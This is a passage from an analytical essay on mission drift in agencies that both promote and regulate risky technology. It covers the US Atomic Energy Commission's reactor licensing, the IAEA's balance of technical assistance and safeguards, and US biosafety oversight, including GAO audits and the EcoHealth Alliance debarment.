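The commission sent Cisler's plans to its Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, a panel of outside experts. In a letter of 6 June 1956, the panel found "insufficient information available at this time to give assurance" that the reactor could run at Lagoona Beach without endangering the public. It had also seen no evidence that the reactor was unsafe. It asked for a much larger program of experiments and would not predict whether they could settle the matter before the reactor's planned start in 1959 or 1960. According to *Controlling the Atom* (Mazuzan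 and Walker, 1984), Harvey Brooks, the Harvard professor who led the panel's work on breeders, was about 95% confident that the experiments would provide the necessary assurance, while some colleagues put the figure as low as 50%. Brooks also wanted a prototype, because new technologies produce surprises that nobody thinks to test for, often in "matters of apparently trivial detail".

In mid-June Cisler had already sent out invitations to a groundbreaking ceremony on 8 August. On 28 June a congressman suggested to Strauss that the companies did not really intend to build the reactor. Strauss replied that they had spent $8 million, and that he had an invitation to the ceremony and intended to go. His commission had not yet decided whether to allow construction. The next day Murray read out the panel's conclusions while asking the same subcommittee for more research money.

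The Joint Committee demanded the letter. At a closed meeting on 11 July, the commission's general manager, Kenneth Fields, argued that handing it over would damage the commission's ability to regulate, and others worried that readers would mistake one adviser's letter for a final decision. The commissioners offered the letter to the Joint Committee on condition that it stay confidential, but the committee rejected that condition. They refused to give it to the governor of Michigan at all. Advisers may well write more frankly in private, but Harold Price, the head of licensing, had already given the company a copy in mid-June. When the commissioners discussed this in October, they released the letter and conceded that their request for confidentiality had been a mistake. The company had been able to read the full safety advice almost four months before the people who would live beside the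 reactor.

The commissioners voted in early August. Harold Price's staff recommended a permit because the company had now promised many of the tests the panel wanted and would need a second license before it could start the reactor. Murray asked the panel's chairman, Rogers McCullough, whether its views had changed since June. McCullough said no, and Murray voted against the permit. Strauss and two others voted in favor. The fifth commissioner, John von Neumann, was ill. Harold Vance, one of the majority, said they were doing "something that we ordinarily would not do", because waiting for reasonable assurance "might delay a very important program".

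Vance's remark shows that the majority knew they were making an exception and made it for the sake of growth. But the commission may not have simply overruled its experts. A week later McCullough told his panel that he did not think the commission had gone against their advice, and he called the outcome "temporarily a happy solution". A half-built reactor without fuel endangers nobody, and the commission could still refuse the second license. Refusing becomes harder, though, once a company has spent tens of millions of dollars on a plant.

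The critics had mixed motives too. Three trade unions challenged the permit, and a union official had recommended the challenge in a private memo, partly to embarrass Strauss, whose preference for private power companies the unions opposed. The governor's own study committee decided that the permit's conditions protected the public adequately. The unions eventually lost in the Supreme Court, and the company finished the reactor. In October 1966 a loose piece of metal, the kind of trivial detail Brooks had worried about, blocked the flow of sodium, and some of the fuel melted. Nobody was hurt.

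Regulatory capture explains this decision poorly. Cisler did not have to push hard, because the commission wanted his reactor to prove that its program worked. Mazuzan and Walker point out that officials could display new reactor buildings and count kilowatts, but the results of good regulation were "largely invisible, intangible, and undramatic". The multitask model predicts this pattern.

### The reforms of 1957

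Clinton Anderson, the senator who chaired the Joint Committee in 1956, responded with a bill that would write the safety panel into law, require it to review every application for a power reactor, and make its reports public. The bill would also require a public hearing on each application. At the time, the commission could issue a permit first and let objectors ask for a hearing afterward.

The commission opposed all three, arguing that they would cause delay and make advisers less candid. In December 1956 it tried to forestall the bill by agreeing to announce permits in advance and publish a summary of the safety case for each. Anderson was not satisfied, and he had leverage because the commission badly needed another law.

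In March 1957 the commission received a study of the possible consequences of a major reactor accident. In the worst case it considered, an accident at a fairly small reactor thirty miles from a city would kill 3,400 people, injure 43,000 and do about $7 billion of damage. Private insurers would cover a reactor for at most $60 million. A few experts were willing to guess how often a large release of radioactivity would happen, and their guesses ranged from once in 100,000 years to once in a billion years for each reactor. With a hundred reactors, the most pessimistic guess implies one such accident every thousand years. The study warned that these numbers had "no demonstrable basis in fact".

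Manufacturers were still worried. General Electric told the Joint Committee that without government protection it would stop work on a large reactor it was building in Illinois. Anderson and Representative Melvin Price had proposed that the government provide $500 million of cover on top of the private insurance. Anderson then added his safety reforms to that proposal, and the commissioners accepted them rather than risk losing the bill. President Eisenhower signed the Price-Anderson Act on 2 September 1957.

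In this case, resource dependence pushed a regulator toward its safety duty. The pressure worked because the commission wanted the insurance more than it disliked the reforms, and because the same committee controlled both. Anderson did not oppose nuclear power, and he expected more open licensing to win public trust and so speed the industry's growth.

The reforms had a large gap from the start, because the commission had to publish its safety panel's warnings but could license a reactor despite them. Representative Chet Holifield, a committee member who thought the insurance was a subsidy, proposed barring the commission from licensing any reactor the panel reported against. The House overwhelmingly rejected his amendment.

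Anderson had also asked whether Congress should take regulation away from the commission. Harold Price and the commission's general counsel, William Mitchell, answered in December 1956 that a separate regulator could not recruit enough good scientists. They argued that specialists would not want to leave the laboratories where the technology was developing, and that regulators needed daily help from colleagues who designed reactors. They added that a single body ought to weigh safety against growth. In March 1957 the Joint Committee's staff reported that the case against separation was persuasive for the time being, mainly, according to Walker and Wellock, because of the recruitment problem.

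This forecast came from officials whose agency stood to lose some of its powers, but it was plausible, since the government had monopolized the technology until three years earlier. The archives cannot show whether it was right, or whether a separate regulator would have refused the Lagoona Beach permit. Such a regulator might have given more weight to the safety panel's advice, or it might have given way to the same members of Congress who were demanding reactors. Evidence on these questions has to come from places and periods in which governments did separate the two jobs.

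### The emergency-cooling tests

The next serious test of the commission's priorities came after a boom in which American utilities ordered 20 nuclear plants in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Many of these plants were several times larger than any then running, and their size undermined an old assumption about safety.

A reactor's fuel goes on producing heat after the chain reaction stops. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt. Engineers had trusted the containment building, the thick shell around the reactor, to hold in the radioactivity if that happened. In 1966 the safety panel persuaded the commission to examine whether the molten core of a very large reactor might breach the containment, and a task force reported the next year that it might. Safety now depended on preventing a meltdown with emergency systems that would flood the core with water, which hardly anyone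 had tested.

The commission had been planning a test reactor for this purpose since the early 1960s, but poor management, design changes and a shortage of money kept delaying it. The commission caused part of the shortage by diverting money from this project and other safety research on ordinary reactors to breeder development, despite objections from both the safety panel and its own regulatory staff. Glenn Seaborg, the commission's chairman from 1961 to 1971, called a working breeder "a priority national goal" because it promised almost unlimited fuel.

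In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran preliminary experiments with an electrically heated model of a reactor core. The model was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet for a real core. The researchers let the cooling water escape through a break and then injected emergency water. Steam pressure inside the vessel held the emergency water back, and about 90% of it flowed out through the break without reaching the core.

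The experiments showed that engineers could not rely on their methods for predicting what would happen in such an accident. This was a serious problem because the commission was approving large reactors partly on the basis of those predictions. The experiments did not prove that the emergency systems in working plants would fail, since the model differed from a real reactor in its size, its design and the channels that carried the water.

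Officials took the result seriously. Harold Price told a task force to report within a month, and Seaborg, for the first time, asked the White House budget office for more money for safety research on ordinary reactors. They also tried to keep it from the public and even from the Joint Committee. Walker and Wellock attribute the secrecy to bad timing. Utilities were short of power and wanted faster licensing, opponents were contesting several new plants, and Seaborg was winning President Nixon's support for the breeder reactor.

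In June 1971, before the task force had finished, the commission issued interim rules that in effect limited how hot reactors could run. Some plants would have to produce less power, so the commission was willing to impose a cost on the industry. But it had written the rules quickly and in secret, which made people distrust them. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a group founded two years earlier to oppose misuses of technology, called them vague, and scientists at the commission's own laboratories shared some of its doubts. The commission then held public hearings that took up 135 days and filled more than 22,000 pages. The final rule made small but important changes to the interim one, which suggests that the commission's engineering judgment was mostly sound, even though it had not been open with the public.

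The 1957 reforms did little to prevent any of this because they dealt with license applications. The safety panel had to publish its opinion of each proposed reactor, but it had no say over the research budget, and the reforms did not require the commission to publish experiments with awkward results. An older duty to keep the Joint Committee informed did apply, but officials withheld the results anyway. The committee was also poorly placed to act as a check because it too wanted breeders and quicker licenses.

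### Growth as the more urgent duty

The commission's historians maintain that officials cared about safety and never ranked growth above it in principle, but saw growth as the more immediate need. Officials had good reason to avoid an accident, since one could ruin the industry, and they trusted scientists to solve the remaining safety problems in time. But companies would not build reactors unless somebody persuaded them to.

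Good evidence supports part of this defense. The commission informally barred reactors from city centers, although utilities wanted to build there. In 1968 most plants released less than 3% of the radioactivity the commission allowed in liquids and less than 1% of what it allowed in gases. One utility executive compared its licensing process to the Spanish Inquisition, a complaint that would be unlikely if the industry had captured the commission.

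The way the commission divided its time and staff supports the critics. In late 1960 the commissioners estimated that they spent between a sixth and a third of their time on regulation. From 1965 to 1970 the regulatory staff grew by about 50% while its caseload grew by about 600%, leaving roughly a fifth as many people for each case. The average review of a construction permit lengthened from about a year to more than eighteen months, so the staff were not simply approving every application. But the commission found money for breeder reactors, and it might have been able to pay for more reviewers too.

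"More immediate" fairly describes how growth looked to the people making each decision. But the commission still treated growth as the more immediate need fifteen years after Lagoona Beach, when the industry was large and the unanswered safety questions had grown. The commission is therefore a partial case of drift under a dual mandate. It regulated extensively but tended to put growth ahead of regulation when the two conflicted, and Congress often wanted it to. Obedience to Congress is a weaker excuse for the concealment, because the law required officials to keep the Joint Committee informed and its members had protested loudly in 1956.

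Events from the summer of 1971 onward suggest that the commission's leaders had more freedom than this defense implies. In July a federal court ruled that the commission had made "a mockery" of a new law requiring agencies to consider the environment. James Schlesinger, who replaced Seaborg as chairman that summer, persuaded his colleagues not to appeal. In October he told industrial groups not to expect the commission "to fight the industry's political, social, and commercial battles", and said it should act mainly as a referee. The dual mandate was still in force, but he interpreted it differently. Since he had also inherited a court defeat and a distrustful public, it is hard to say how much of the change was due to him.

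Changing the commission's reputation proved harder. In 1972 it suffered another public embarrassment over a plan to store radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine. It had announced the plan before studying the geology thoroughly. By the time Congress considered breaking up the commission, opponents of nuclear power wanted a stricter regulator, and utilities wanted one that would license their plants faster.

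## The International Atomic Energy Agency: histories and a statistical test

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in Vienna in 1957. Like the American commission, it had a mandate to both promote and control nuclear technology, but its work shifted toward control over the following decades. It has helped many countries to different degrees, so researchers can compare them statistically to test whether promotion undermined control.

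Article II of the IAEA's statute puts promoting atomic energy first. It also requires the agency to keep its help from serving military purposes, but only "so far as it is able". This second duty covered only materials, equipment and information provided through the agency, plus whatever else governments asked it to inspect. A country that built its own reactor, or bought one from an ally, had no obligations to the agency unless it agreed to inspections.

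### Promotion first, inspection later

President Eisenhower proposed the agency in a speech to the United Nations in December 1953. He suggested that the United States and the Soviet Union donate nuclear material to a common stockpile for civilian use, which he hoped would also limit the Soviet arsenal. *The Evolution of a Nonproliferation Icon* (Davenport, 2022) reports that the speech did not mention safeguards, the checks that a country is not diverting civilian nuclear material to weapons. Negotiators added safeguards because they worried about sharing material so widely. The agency hired its first inspector two years after it opened and carried out its first inspection in 1962.

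Few members were in a hurry for inspections. Developing countries had joined for the technical help, and some called inspection "great power imperialism". Industrialized countries feared that inspectors would steal commercial secrets. Rentetzi, Buns and colleagues (2024) discuss this period in *Roundtable Review 15-24*, in their reviews of Elisabeth Roehrlich's *Inspectors for Peace* (2022), a history of the agency based on its newly opened archives and interviews with former officials.

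The Non-Proliferation Treaty, signed in 1968 and in force from 1970, changed the agency's work. Members without nuclear weapons promised not to acquire them and agreed to let the agency inspect all their civilian nuclear material. The agency had no part in writing the treaty, which diplomats negotiated in Geneva. *Inspectors for Peace by Elisabeth Roehrlich* (Reyes, 2024) quotes Roehrlich's judgment that the agency's founders had "neither envisioned, nor explicitly excluded" such a role.

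Embarrassments slowly led to further powers for the agency. In May 1974 two of its inspectors were asleep in an Indian hotel when the army tested a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. One of them, Dimitri Perricos, learned of the test from the morning newspapers. India had used a Canadian reactor and American heavy water, both supplied for civilian purposes. After the Gulf War of 1991, the agency learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons program at an undeclared site next to one that inspectors knew. In 1997 the agency's board approved a model agreement that gives inspectors more information and wider access, but signing is voluntary and several countries have refused.

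"Drift" only partly describes this history. The statute always allowed the agency to inspect, and governments expanded that role by treaty, so most of the change came from a new mandate. But promotion lost its priority in practice, even though Article II still put it first, and developing countries complained about this from the 1970s onward. Pressure from the two superpowers, which both wanted to stop other countries from getting the bomb, was enough to move an agency with a dual mandate away from promotion.

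The agency's work on reactor accidents changed much less. Its members regarded safety as a national matter, and it did not learn of the 1986 Chernobyl explosion until three days later. Toshihiro Higuchi, one of the reviewers in Rentetzi and colleagues, writes that its attempts to reassure the public afterward led critics to accuse it of favoring nuclear power over health. The agency responded by making its promotional work less conspicuous. Governments gave it a somewhat larger role in safety, but few would let it review their power plants.

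### Who pays and who votes

The agency funds its two main jobs, inspection and the promotion of nuclear technology, in different ways. Under its statute, members share the cost of inspections on a fixed scale modeled on United Nations dues. Technical assistance depends on charges to recipients and voluntary contributions. Donors can therefore cut technical assistance without cutting inspections, which should protect the agency's efforts to restrain the technology.

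The voting rules weaken this protection. The budget needs a two-thirds majority both on the Board of Governors and in the General Conference, where each member has one vote. Many members receive assistance and see inspection mainly as a burden, and they can block an increase in spending on inspectors if more than a third of those voting object. Since the 1970s, developing countries have repeatedly resisted stronger safeguards while demanding more access to technology. Davenport reports that the Group of 77, a coalition of developing countries, was still campaigning for more assistance in 2022.

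Resource dependence therefore pulls the agency in two directions. Rich countries supply most of the money and tend to care more about inspection. Poorer countries want assistance, and they make up much of the membership, without which the agency could inspect far fewer places.

The rules for screening projects give little weight to the risk of weapons development. Before approving a project, the board must consider its usefulness, its funding, its health and safety standards and the special needs of poorer regions, among other things. The list omits the risk that the project might help a weapons program, although the board may weigh any other matter it finds relevant. The statute also forbids political conditions beyond its own terms, which makes it hard to turn down a member merely because others distrust its government. The recipient must promise not to use the help for military purposes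 and must accept safeguards on the project, but inspectors can measure uranium much more easily than they can track what an engineer has learned.

Officials also have little to gain from refusing projects. They can count the projects they complete, but nobody can count the weapons programs their refusals prevented. Holmstrom and Milgrom described this problem of measurable and unmeasurable duties.

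### Does assistance lead to weapons programs?

Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow tested this in *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), using data on countries from 1972 to 2000. They counted the agency's projects on the nuclear fuel cycle, which runs from mining uranium to dealing with used fuel. Two steps in the cycle can also produce material for a bomb: enrichment, which concentrates the kind of uranium that splits most easily, and reprocessing, which extracts plutonium from used fuel.

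They used logit models, which relate the odds of a yes-or-no event to several factors at once. In its simplest form, such a model would be

ln[p / (1 − p)] = a + b × (fuel-cycle projects) + (control variables)

In this equation, p is the probability of a weapons program in a given year, and b is positive if countries with more projects have higher odds of one. The control variables are other factors that could push a country toward the bomb. Studies in this field usually include its wealth, industrial capacity, rivalries and alliances. A rich country with a hostile neighbor might both receive many projects and want weapons, so without these controls b could be positive even if the projects had no effect.

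*Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (Miller 2017) reports that Brown and Kaplow found that countries receiving the agency's help with the fuel cycle were more likely to pursue nuclear weapons. Even a small yearly risk adds up over time. For example, a country with a 0.5% chance of starting a weapons program each year would have an almost 10% chance of starting one within twenty years.

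The finding depends on few cases. Miller lists only seventeen countries that sought nuclear weapons between 1954 and 2009, and several, including France, Israel and China, started before 1972. Scholars also disagree about some of the rest, such as Argentina, which may never have intended to build a bomb. Reclassifying two or three countries could therefore change the result noticeably.

Reverse causation is a more serious difficulty. A government that has already decided to seek a bomb has good reason to ask for help with uranium processing, and will describe the purpose as peaceful. Assistance and weapons programs would then be correlated even if the assistance had no effect. Similarly, France, North Korea, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan all began building power reactors after they had started to pursue weapons.

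Brown and Kaplow also ran models with lags, which relate a weapons program to assistance from earlier years. This rules out the simplest kind of reverse causation, since assistance in 1982 cannot be a response to a program that began in 1985. But the government may have already wanted the option of a bomb in 1982 and asked for help with that in mind. The start dates are also uncertain because governments hide these programs. If the program began in 1980 but researchers date it to 1985, the 1982 assistance came after the program started.

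A better test would use changes in assistance that were unrelated to the recipients' plans. Because the agency relies on voluntary contributions, a shortfall in donations might provide such a change. If countries that lost projects for this reason became less likely to start weapons programs than similar countries that kept theirs, the case against assistance would be much stronger. Until then, the finding is a good reason to screen fuel-cycle projects carefully, since the agency should not help applicants that already want weapons, but it is weaker evidence that the assistance caused weapons programs.

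### What promotion bought

Roehrlich accepts that sharing nuclear technology is risky, but argues that promoting it made inspection possible. Governments joined the agency and stayed because they got something they wanted. The broad membership made safeguards look like more than a superpower cartel, and the agency's reputation as a technical body let Soviet and American experts work together. On this view, an agency that only inspected would have had fewer members and less access.

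Brown and Kaplow's study cannot settle this because it compares countries that received more assistance with countries that received less. If promotion brought nearly every government into the inspection system, members that received few or no projects would benefit too, and the comparison would not measure that benefit. Assistance could make weapons programs more likely in the countries that received the most of it and still reduce the number of programs worldwide.

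Akira Kurosaki, a historian of nuclear policy writing in Rentetzi and colleagues, points out that Roehrlich judges the agency by its legitimacy and endurance and does not assess whether it stopped countries from getting weapons. Kurosaki adds that she does not establish how seriously the agency's leaders feared for its survival, or whether members would have left if it had restricted assistance. In her reply, Roehrlich agrees that she did not measure the agency's success in preventing proliferation, and refers readers to political scientists, including Brown and Kaplow. She calls the question about restricting assistance "mostly an academic question", because the statute requires the agency both to share technology and to control it.

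Kurosaki's objection matters for the study of mission drift because an organization that had replaced its purpose with its own survival would also keep its members and its legitimacy. Endurance therefore doesn't show whether an organization has succeeded or displaced its goals. Reyes is harsher, and argues that the agency survived the Cold War but hardly thrived, because the great powers designed it to preserve their own position. Roehrlich's archival evidence shows why governments wanted to join, but not how much assistance was needed to keep them. The agency might have offered help with medicine and farming while being much stricter about the fuel cycle.

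### Why help may not produce a bomb

The wider dispute covers all civilian nuclear assistance, most of which countries give one another directly. Matthew Kroenig found that sensitive help, such as reprocessing technology, makes the recipient more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. Matthew Fuhrmann found the same for ordinary cooperation agreements. Philipp Bleek's models supported neither finding, and in some of his results countries with more civilian assistance were less likely to acquire weapons. He suspected that he had left out a relevant factor.

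Hymans (2011), in *Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation*, gives a reason to take such results seriously. Foreign training and conferences give scientists reputations and job offers abroad. They then give up more by doing secret weapons work, because they cannot publish it, and they can complain or leave more easily. A badly run program may lose its best people this way.

Yugoslavia was his test case. It received three research reactors and reprocessing technology from American, Soviet and European programs when controls were minimal. In 1964 Slobodan Nakićenović, who ran the country's nuclear commission day to day, left to become the IAEA's director of safeguards. By 1968 a fifth of the scientific staff at the Vinča institute were working abroad. At a meeting in 1974, a few weeks after India's test, President Tito ordered his officials to build a bomb, but the project failed.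 Less than a month after the meeting, Ivo Slaus, a physicist who had attended it, left for a long-planned research visit to a US Navy laboratory in Washington.

Foreign ties were one cause among several. The government had opened its borders around 1965 and halved the nuclear budget in 1966, and the program was poorly managed throughout. Hymans claims only that assistance made these problems worse and hastened the collapse. He accepts that assistance helped some countries, including India, which had enough scientists to benefit despite losing some.

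His argument about whether countries can finish weapons programs is compatible with Brown and Kaplow's finding, which concerns whether countries start them. Assistance might lead more governments to start weapons programs while making some of them more likely to fail.

Miller instead studies countries that build reactors to generate electricity, and finds that between 1954 and 2000 they were not significantly more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons. Twenty-eight countries had power reactors in operation or under construction and never pursued the bomb. Only five countries started an energy program before a weapons program, and of those, only Argentina had a power reactor running when it began pursuing weapons.

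Miller suggests two political reasons. Energy programs attract inspectors and foreign intelligence agencies, so a weapons program beside one is easier to discover. Energy programs also make sanctions more damaging, because most countries with power reactors import fuel. In 2017, thirty-one countries ran nuclear power plants, but only twelve made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Governments that wanted to develop weapons secretly often avoided energy programs. Israel, for example, secretly built a reactor and a reprocessing plant with French help in the late 1950s.

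A country can receive help with the fuel cycle without building a power station, so Miller's results do not refute Brown and Kaplow's. Together they suggest that promoting reactors that run on imported fuel is less risky for the agency than teaching countries to make bomb material. Miller's two restraints also depend heavily on governments determined to enforce them. In the 1970s, for example, the United States wholly or partly succeeded in blocking, or attaching stricter safeguards to, sales of reprocessing and enrichment technology to Brazil, Iran, Pakistan, South Korea and Taiwan.

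### The balance in 2025 and a comparison

Roehrlich thought the agency had toned down its promotion of nuclear power. Sauter (2023) disagrees in a review of *Inspectors for Peace*, citing the agency's large pavilions at the 2021 and 2022 United Nations climate conferences and its work on new kinds of reactor. Concern about climate change and high fuel prices had made nuclear power attractive again.

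Both roles were prominent in June 2025. On 12 June the agency's board found that Iran was violating its safeguards obligations. Over the next two weeks, Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites. The agency's promotional work was growing again, and at the end of those two weeks it signed a partnership with the World Bank to support nuclear power in developing countries. In early July Iran suspended its cooperation with the agency, and inspectors now had no access in the country where many governments most wanted them.

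The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which has inspected chemical sites and weapons stockpiles since 1997, is a useful comparison because its promotional role is small. It offers some training and research support for peaceful chemistry, but it mainly verifies that members destroy their chemical weapons and do not make new ones. By July 2023, it had confirmed the destruction of every stockpile declared by its 193 member states.

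The OPCW therefore counts against the idea that an inspectorate always needs a large promotional program to attract members. But the chemical treaty had other advantages in attracting them. It bans the weapons for everyone, whereas the Non-Proliferation Treaty lets five countries keep theirs and offers the rest peaceful technology partly in return for forgoing them. It also restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that stay out, and most governments did not need an international agency to help them start a chemical industry. A small promotional role has not guaranteed compliance, either. Syria joined in 2013 under threat of American air strikes, and OPCW investigators later concluded that the Syrian air force had used chemical weapons after the country joined.

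## Biosafety and biodefence bodies: evidence from audits and investigations

Inspectors can look for chemical weapons without making any, but scientists who develop a vaccine or a diagnostic test usually have to work with the pathogen. A government that takes the threat from disease more seriously will therefore tend to build more laboratories and give more people access to dangerous microbes. It may also fund research that makes a microbe more dangerous, to learn what nature could produce. All of this can be faithful to the founding purpose and still make an accident or a theft more likely.

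Much of the best evidence on these bodies comes from auditors and official inquiries. Auditors can demand receipts, grant files and inspection records, so they are good at finding out where money went and whether people followed the rules. They are much less able to determine why officials acted as they did, and they cannot count the epidemics that research prevented.

### The anthrax letters

In autumn 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to media offices and two US senators. Twenty-two people fell ill and five died. In 2008 the FBI concluded that the sender was Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist who worked on anthrax vaccines at the US Army Medical Research Institute of Infectious Diseases in Maryland. He died by suicide that July, while the FBI was preparing charges. *Panel Review Questions FBI Theory in Anthrax Attacks After 9/11* (Thomas, Cloherty and Ryan, 2011) reports that he maintained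 his innocence until his death.

The FBI had asked the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, to review its laboratory evidence. Their committee agreed that the FBI had identified the right strain, and that the spores in the letters were genetically similar to those in a flask at Ivins's institute. But it found that the scientific evidence alone could not establish where the anthrax came from, according to the National Academies' *Science Alone Does Not Establish Source of Anthrax Used in 2001 Mailings*. The Associated Press (2011) reported that the committee's head called the evidence "consistent with their conclusions but not as definitive as stated". The committee did not assess the rest of the FBI's case, and the National Research Council's *Review of the Scientific Approaches Used During the FBI's Investigation* (2011) offers no view on anyone's guilt. Ivins died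 before a trial, so no court tested the evidence against him.

The Ivins case is relevant here because a defensive program creates insiders with both the skill and the access to do harm, and their number grows with the program. Even if the FBI was right, though, a crime by one employee is not mission drift. Prosecutors suggested that Ivins wanted to revive support for a troubled vaccine program. That would be an extreme case of someone putting a program ahead of its purpose, but it is a theory about his motives, and he was dead and could not respond to it.

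### The growth of high-containment laboratories

The attack led the U.S. government to spend much more on biodefense, including on new high-containment laboratories, which operate at the two highest of four biosafety levels. If the FBI was right, the attack came from inside the biodefense program itself, though officials did not know this when they began expanding it.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programs for Congress, examined the expansion of these laboratories in *High-Containment Laboratories* (2009). It found that each department had considered only the laboratories it needed for its own mission, and that no agency was responsible for deciding how many the country needed or for assessing their combined risk. GAO asked the president's National Security Advisor to name a single body to do both.

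The White House refused to give one body this job. A follow-up report, GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2013), quotes a national security official's reply that doing so was "not in the best interests of U.S. national security". When GAO asked for the criteria behind that judgment, the official's office referred further questions to the White House science office. Officials there thought a government-wide evaluation of laboratories would be too broad and cumbersome, but supported periodic reviews of biodefense research requirements. They also disputed that the number of laboratories had grown and that growth had increased the risk.

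GAO had the better evidence on the number of laboratories, though it was incomplete. Nobody had a reliable national total, so the auditors counted the laboratories registered with the Federal Select Agent Program, which regulates the possession of certain dangerous microbes and toxins. That count rose about 10%, from 1,362 in 2008 to 1,495 in 2010.

GAO argued that every laboratory has some chance of an accident, so adding laboratories adds to the total national risk. If each laboratory had a one in a thousand chance of a serious accident in a given year, the country could expect 1.36 such accidents a year with 1,362 laboratories and 1.50 with 1,495. But if better equipment and training cut the risk at every laboratory by a tenth, the larger number of laboratories would produce 1.35, slightly fewer than the smaller number did before the improvements. GAO's argument therefore holds if the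 old laboratories stay as they were, but can fail if safety improves everywhere. GAO did not estimate the size of the increase, and because no body collected the figures, neither GAO nor those who disagreed with it could show how the total risk had actually changed.

Some known failures were mundane. A new Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) laboratory in Atlanta, built for the most dangerous pathogens, lost power. Investigators found that construction workers on a neighboring site had earlier cut a grounding cable. The laboratory's managers had not noticed. CDC officials said that local building codes did not require them to monitor the cable, and the country had no special building code for such laboratories. No microbe escaped. In June 2014 CDC staff sent another laboratory live anthrax bacteria that they believed were dead, and the next month Food and Drug Administration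 researchers found forgotten vials of smallpox virus in a cold room.

"Drift" is a poor description of the expansion, because the agencies' mission was to prepare for biological attack, and that may have required more laboratories. But nobody worked out how many it required, so nobody can say whether or when the program exceeded that number. The growth was the sum of decisions that each department could defend separately.

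GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories*, its 2017 testimony to Congress, cites earlier findings that oversight was duplicative, fragmented and dependent on self-policing. GAO's *High Risk Research* (2026) reports that the recommendation for a single responsible body was still open in December 2025, sixteen years after GAO first made it. The refusal to put one body in charge of the total stands out because agencies had carried out all but nine of the 58 recommendations on the safety of pathogen research that the report counts over the past decade.

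### EcoHealth Alliance

EcoHealth Alliance began in 1971 as a wildlife charity inspired by the British conservationist Gerald Durrell. It operated for years as Wildlife Trust before taking its present name in 2010, arguing that conservation and human health are linked because many new diseases come from wild animals whose habitats people have disturbed. By the late 2010s most of its income came from US government agencies, which were paying it to find dangerous viruses before they spread. A National Institutes of Health (NIH) grant that began in 2014 funded research on bat coronaviruses, and EcoHealth passed part of the money to the Wuhan Institute of Virology in China.

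The change of name resembles what Grimes and colleagues call abstracting, and the change in income is what resource dependence theory predicts. But the charity helped found a research consortium on wildlife disease in 1997, before the largest virus grants existed, so the money cannot have created its interest in disease. More probably, the money determined which of the charity's interests grew. A conservationist who donated in the 1970s to save endangered animals might well have called this drift. The charity's leaders could reply that preventing pandemics gave governments a reason to protect forests. Accounts and grant files show how far the spending moved, but not whether the leaders believed that reply.

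Some scientists and intelligence agencies think the virus that causes COVID-19 passed to people from animals, and others think it escaped during research in Wuhan. The available evidence has not settled the question. The argument here does not depend on the answer, because the official case against EcoHealth concerned how it managed and reported on public money.

NIH belongs to the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which suspended EcoHealth from federal funding in May 2024. On 17 January 2025 the department debarred the charity and its former president, Peter Daszak, for five years. The formal ground in its notice was that EcoHealth lacked the "present responsibility" to take part in federal programs (HHS, 2025). The House Oversight Committee's *HHS Formally Debars EcoHealth Alliance, Dr. Peter Daszak* (2025) credits the decision to evidence from a congressional investigation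 and accuses the charity of wrongdoing in much stronger terms. It is a press release from the committee's Republican majority, and the department's own papers are a better guide to why HHS acted.

EcoHealth contested the case for eight months. One charge was that it had filed a progress report on the coronavirus grant almost two years late. EcoHealth answered that it had tried to file on time but NIH's online system had locked it out. HHS did not accept this explanation, and its *Action Referral Memorandum for the Debarment of EcoHealth Alliance, Inc* (2025) lists a forensic summary of the system's logs among its evidence. Another charge was that EcoHealth had failed to obtain laboratory records from Wuhan. EcoHealth said it had passed on NIH's request and could not force a foreign institute to comply. HHS had already taken action against the Wuhan institute in 2023.

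EcoHealth also denied that it had supported gain-of-function research as the rules then defined it. Such research gives an organism new or stronger traits, and the disputed kind may make a pathogen spread more easily or cause worse disease. NIH had considered this question in 2016 and let the work continue, on condition that EcoHealth stop and report if an altered virus grew much better than expected. EcoHealth had itself proposed the core of that condition. NIH later said EcoHealth had broken the condition, while EcoHealth said it had reported the result. A funder that has approved a project and agreed on its safety terms with the grantee is badly placed to judge afterward whether the approval was a mistake.

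In January 2023, the department's inspector general, an internal but independent auditor, had blamed both NIH and EcoHealth. HHS's *Action Referral Memorandum for Dr. Peter Daszak* (2024) cites the audit, whose title states that they "did not effectively monitor awards and subawards". The auditors identified $89,171 in costs that EcoHealth should not have charged to its grants, and also found that NIH had not followed proper procedure when it ended the coronavirus grant in 2020. HHS could bar EcoHealth from future grants, but it had no comparable penalty for NIH, its own agency.

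### NIH as funder and overseer

NIH is the world's largest public funder of biomedical research. It has also written safety rules for that research since the 1970s, when it issued guidelines for experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. These two roles are close to a dual mandate, though much of NIH's power over safety comes from government policy and its grant conditions rather than from a statute. NIH was a research agency before it took on the job of control, so it did not drift into this position from a protective one.

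Under a framework that HHS adopted in 2017, funding agencies had to refer a proposal to the department for extra review if they "reasonably anticipated" that it would create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. This is a microbe that someone has made more transmissible or more harmful, and that is probably both deadly and able to spread uncontrollably among people. GAO's *Public Health Preparedness* (2023) found that HHS had never set a standard for reasonable anticipation. The funding agencies therefore decided case by case which proposals the department would review.

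The Hill's *HHS policy for monitoring gain-of-function virus research unclear, GAO says* reports that the department reviewed only three proposals between 2017 and the audit, all from NIH, and that its advice was not binding. That is few for a funder of NIH's size, and could mean either that NIH rarely considered such research or that its staff read the rule narrowly. Outsiders can't tell which without a written standard or a sample of the proposals that NIH chose not to refer.

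GAO judges oversight partly by independence, which it defines as structural separation from the bodies under review. A department that reviews its own agencies' grants meets this test poorly. The arrangement has advantages, though. NIH's scientists understand the experiments, and the agency can refuse money or attach conditions before work begins, which is quicker than prosecuting afterward. HHS also has to weigh safety against speed in an emergency. Its officials told GAO that adding the COVID-19 virus to the list of regulated microbes would have burdened clinics and testing laboratories with inspections during the pandemic.

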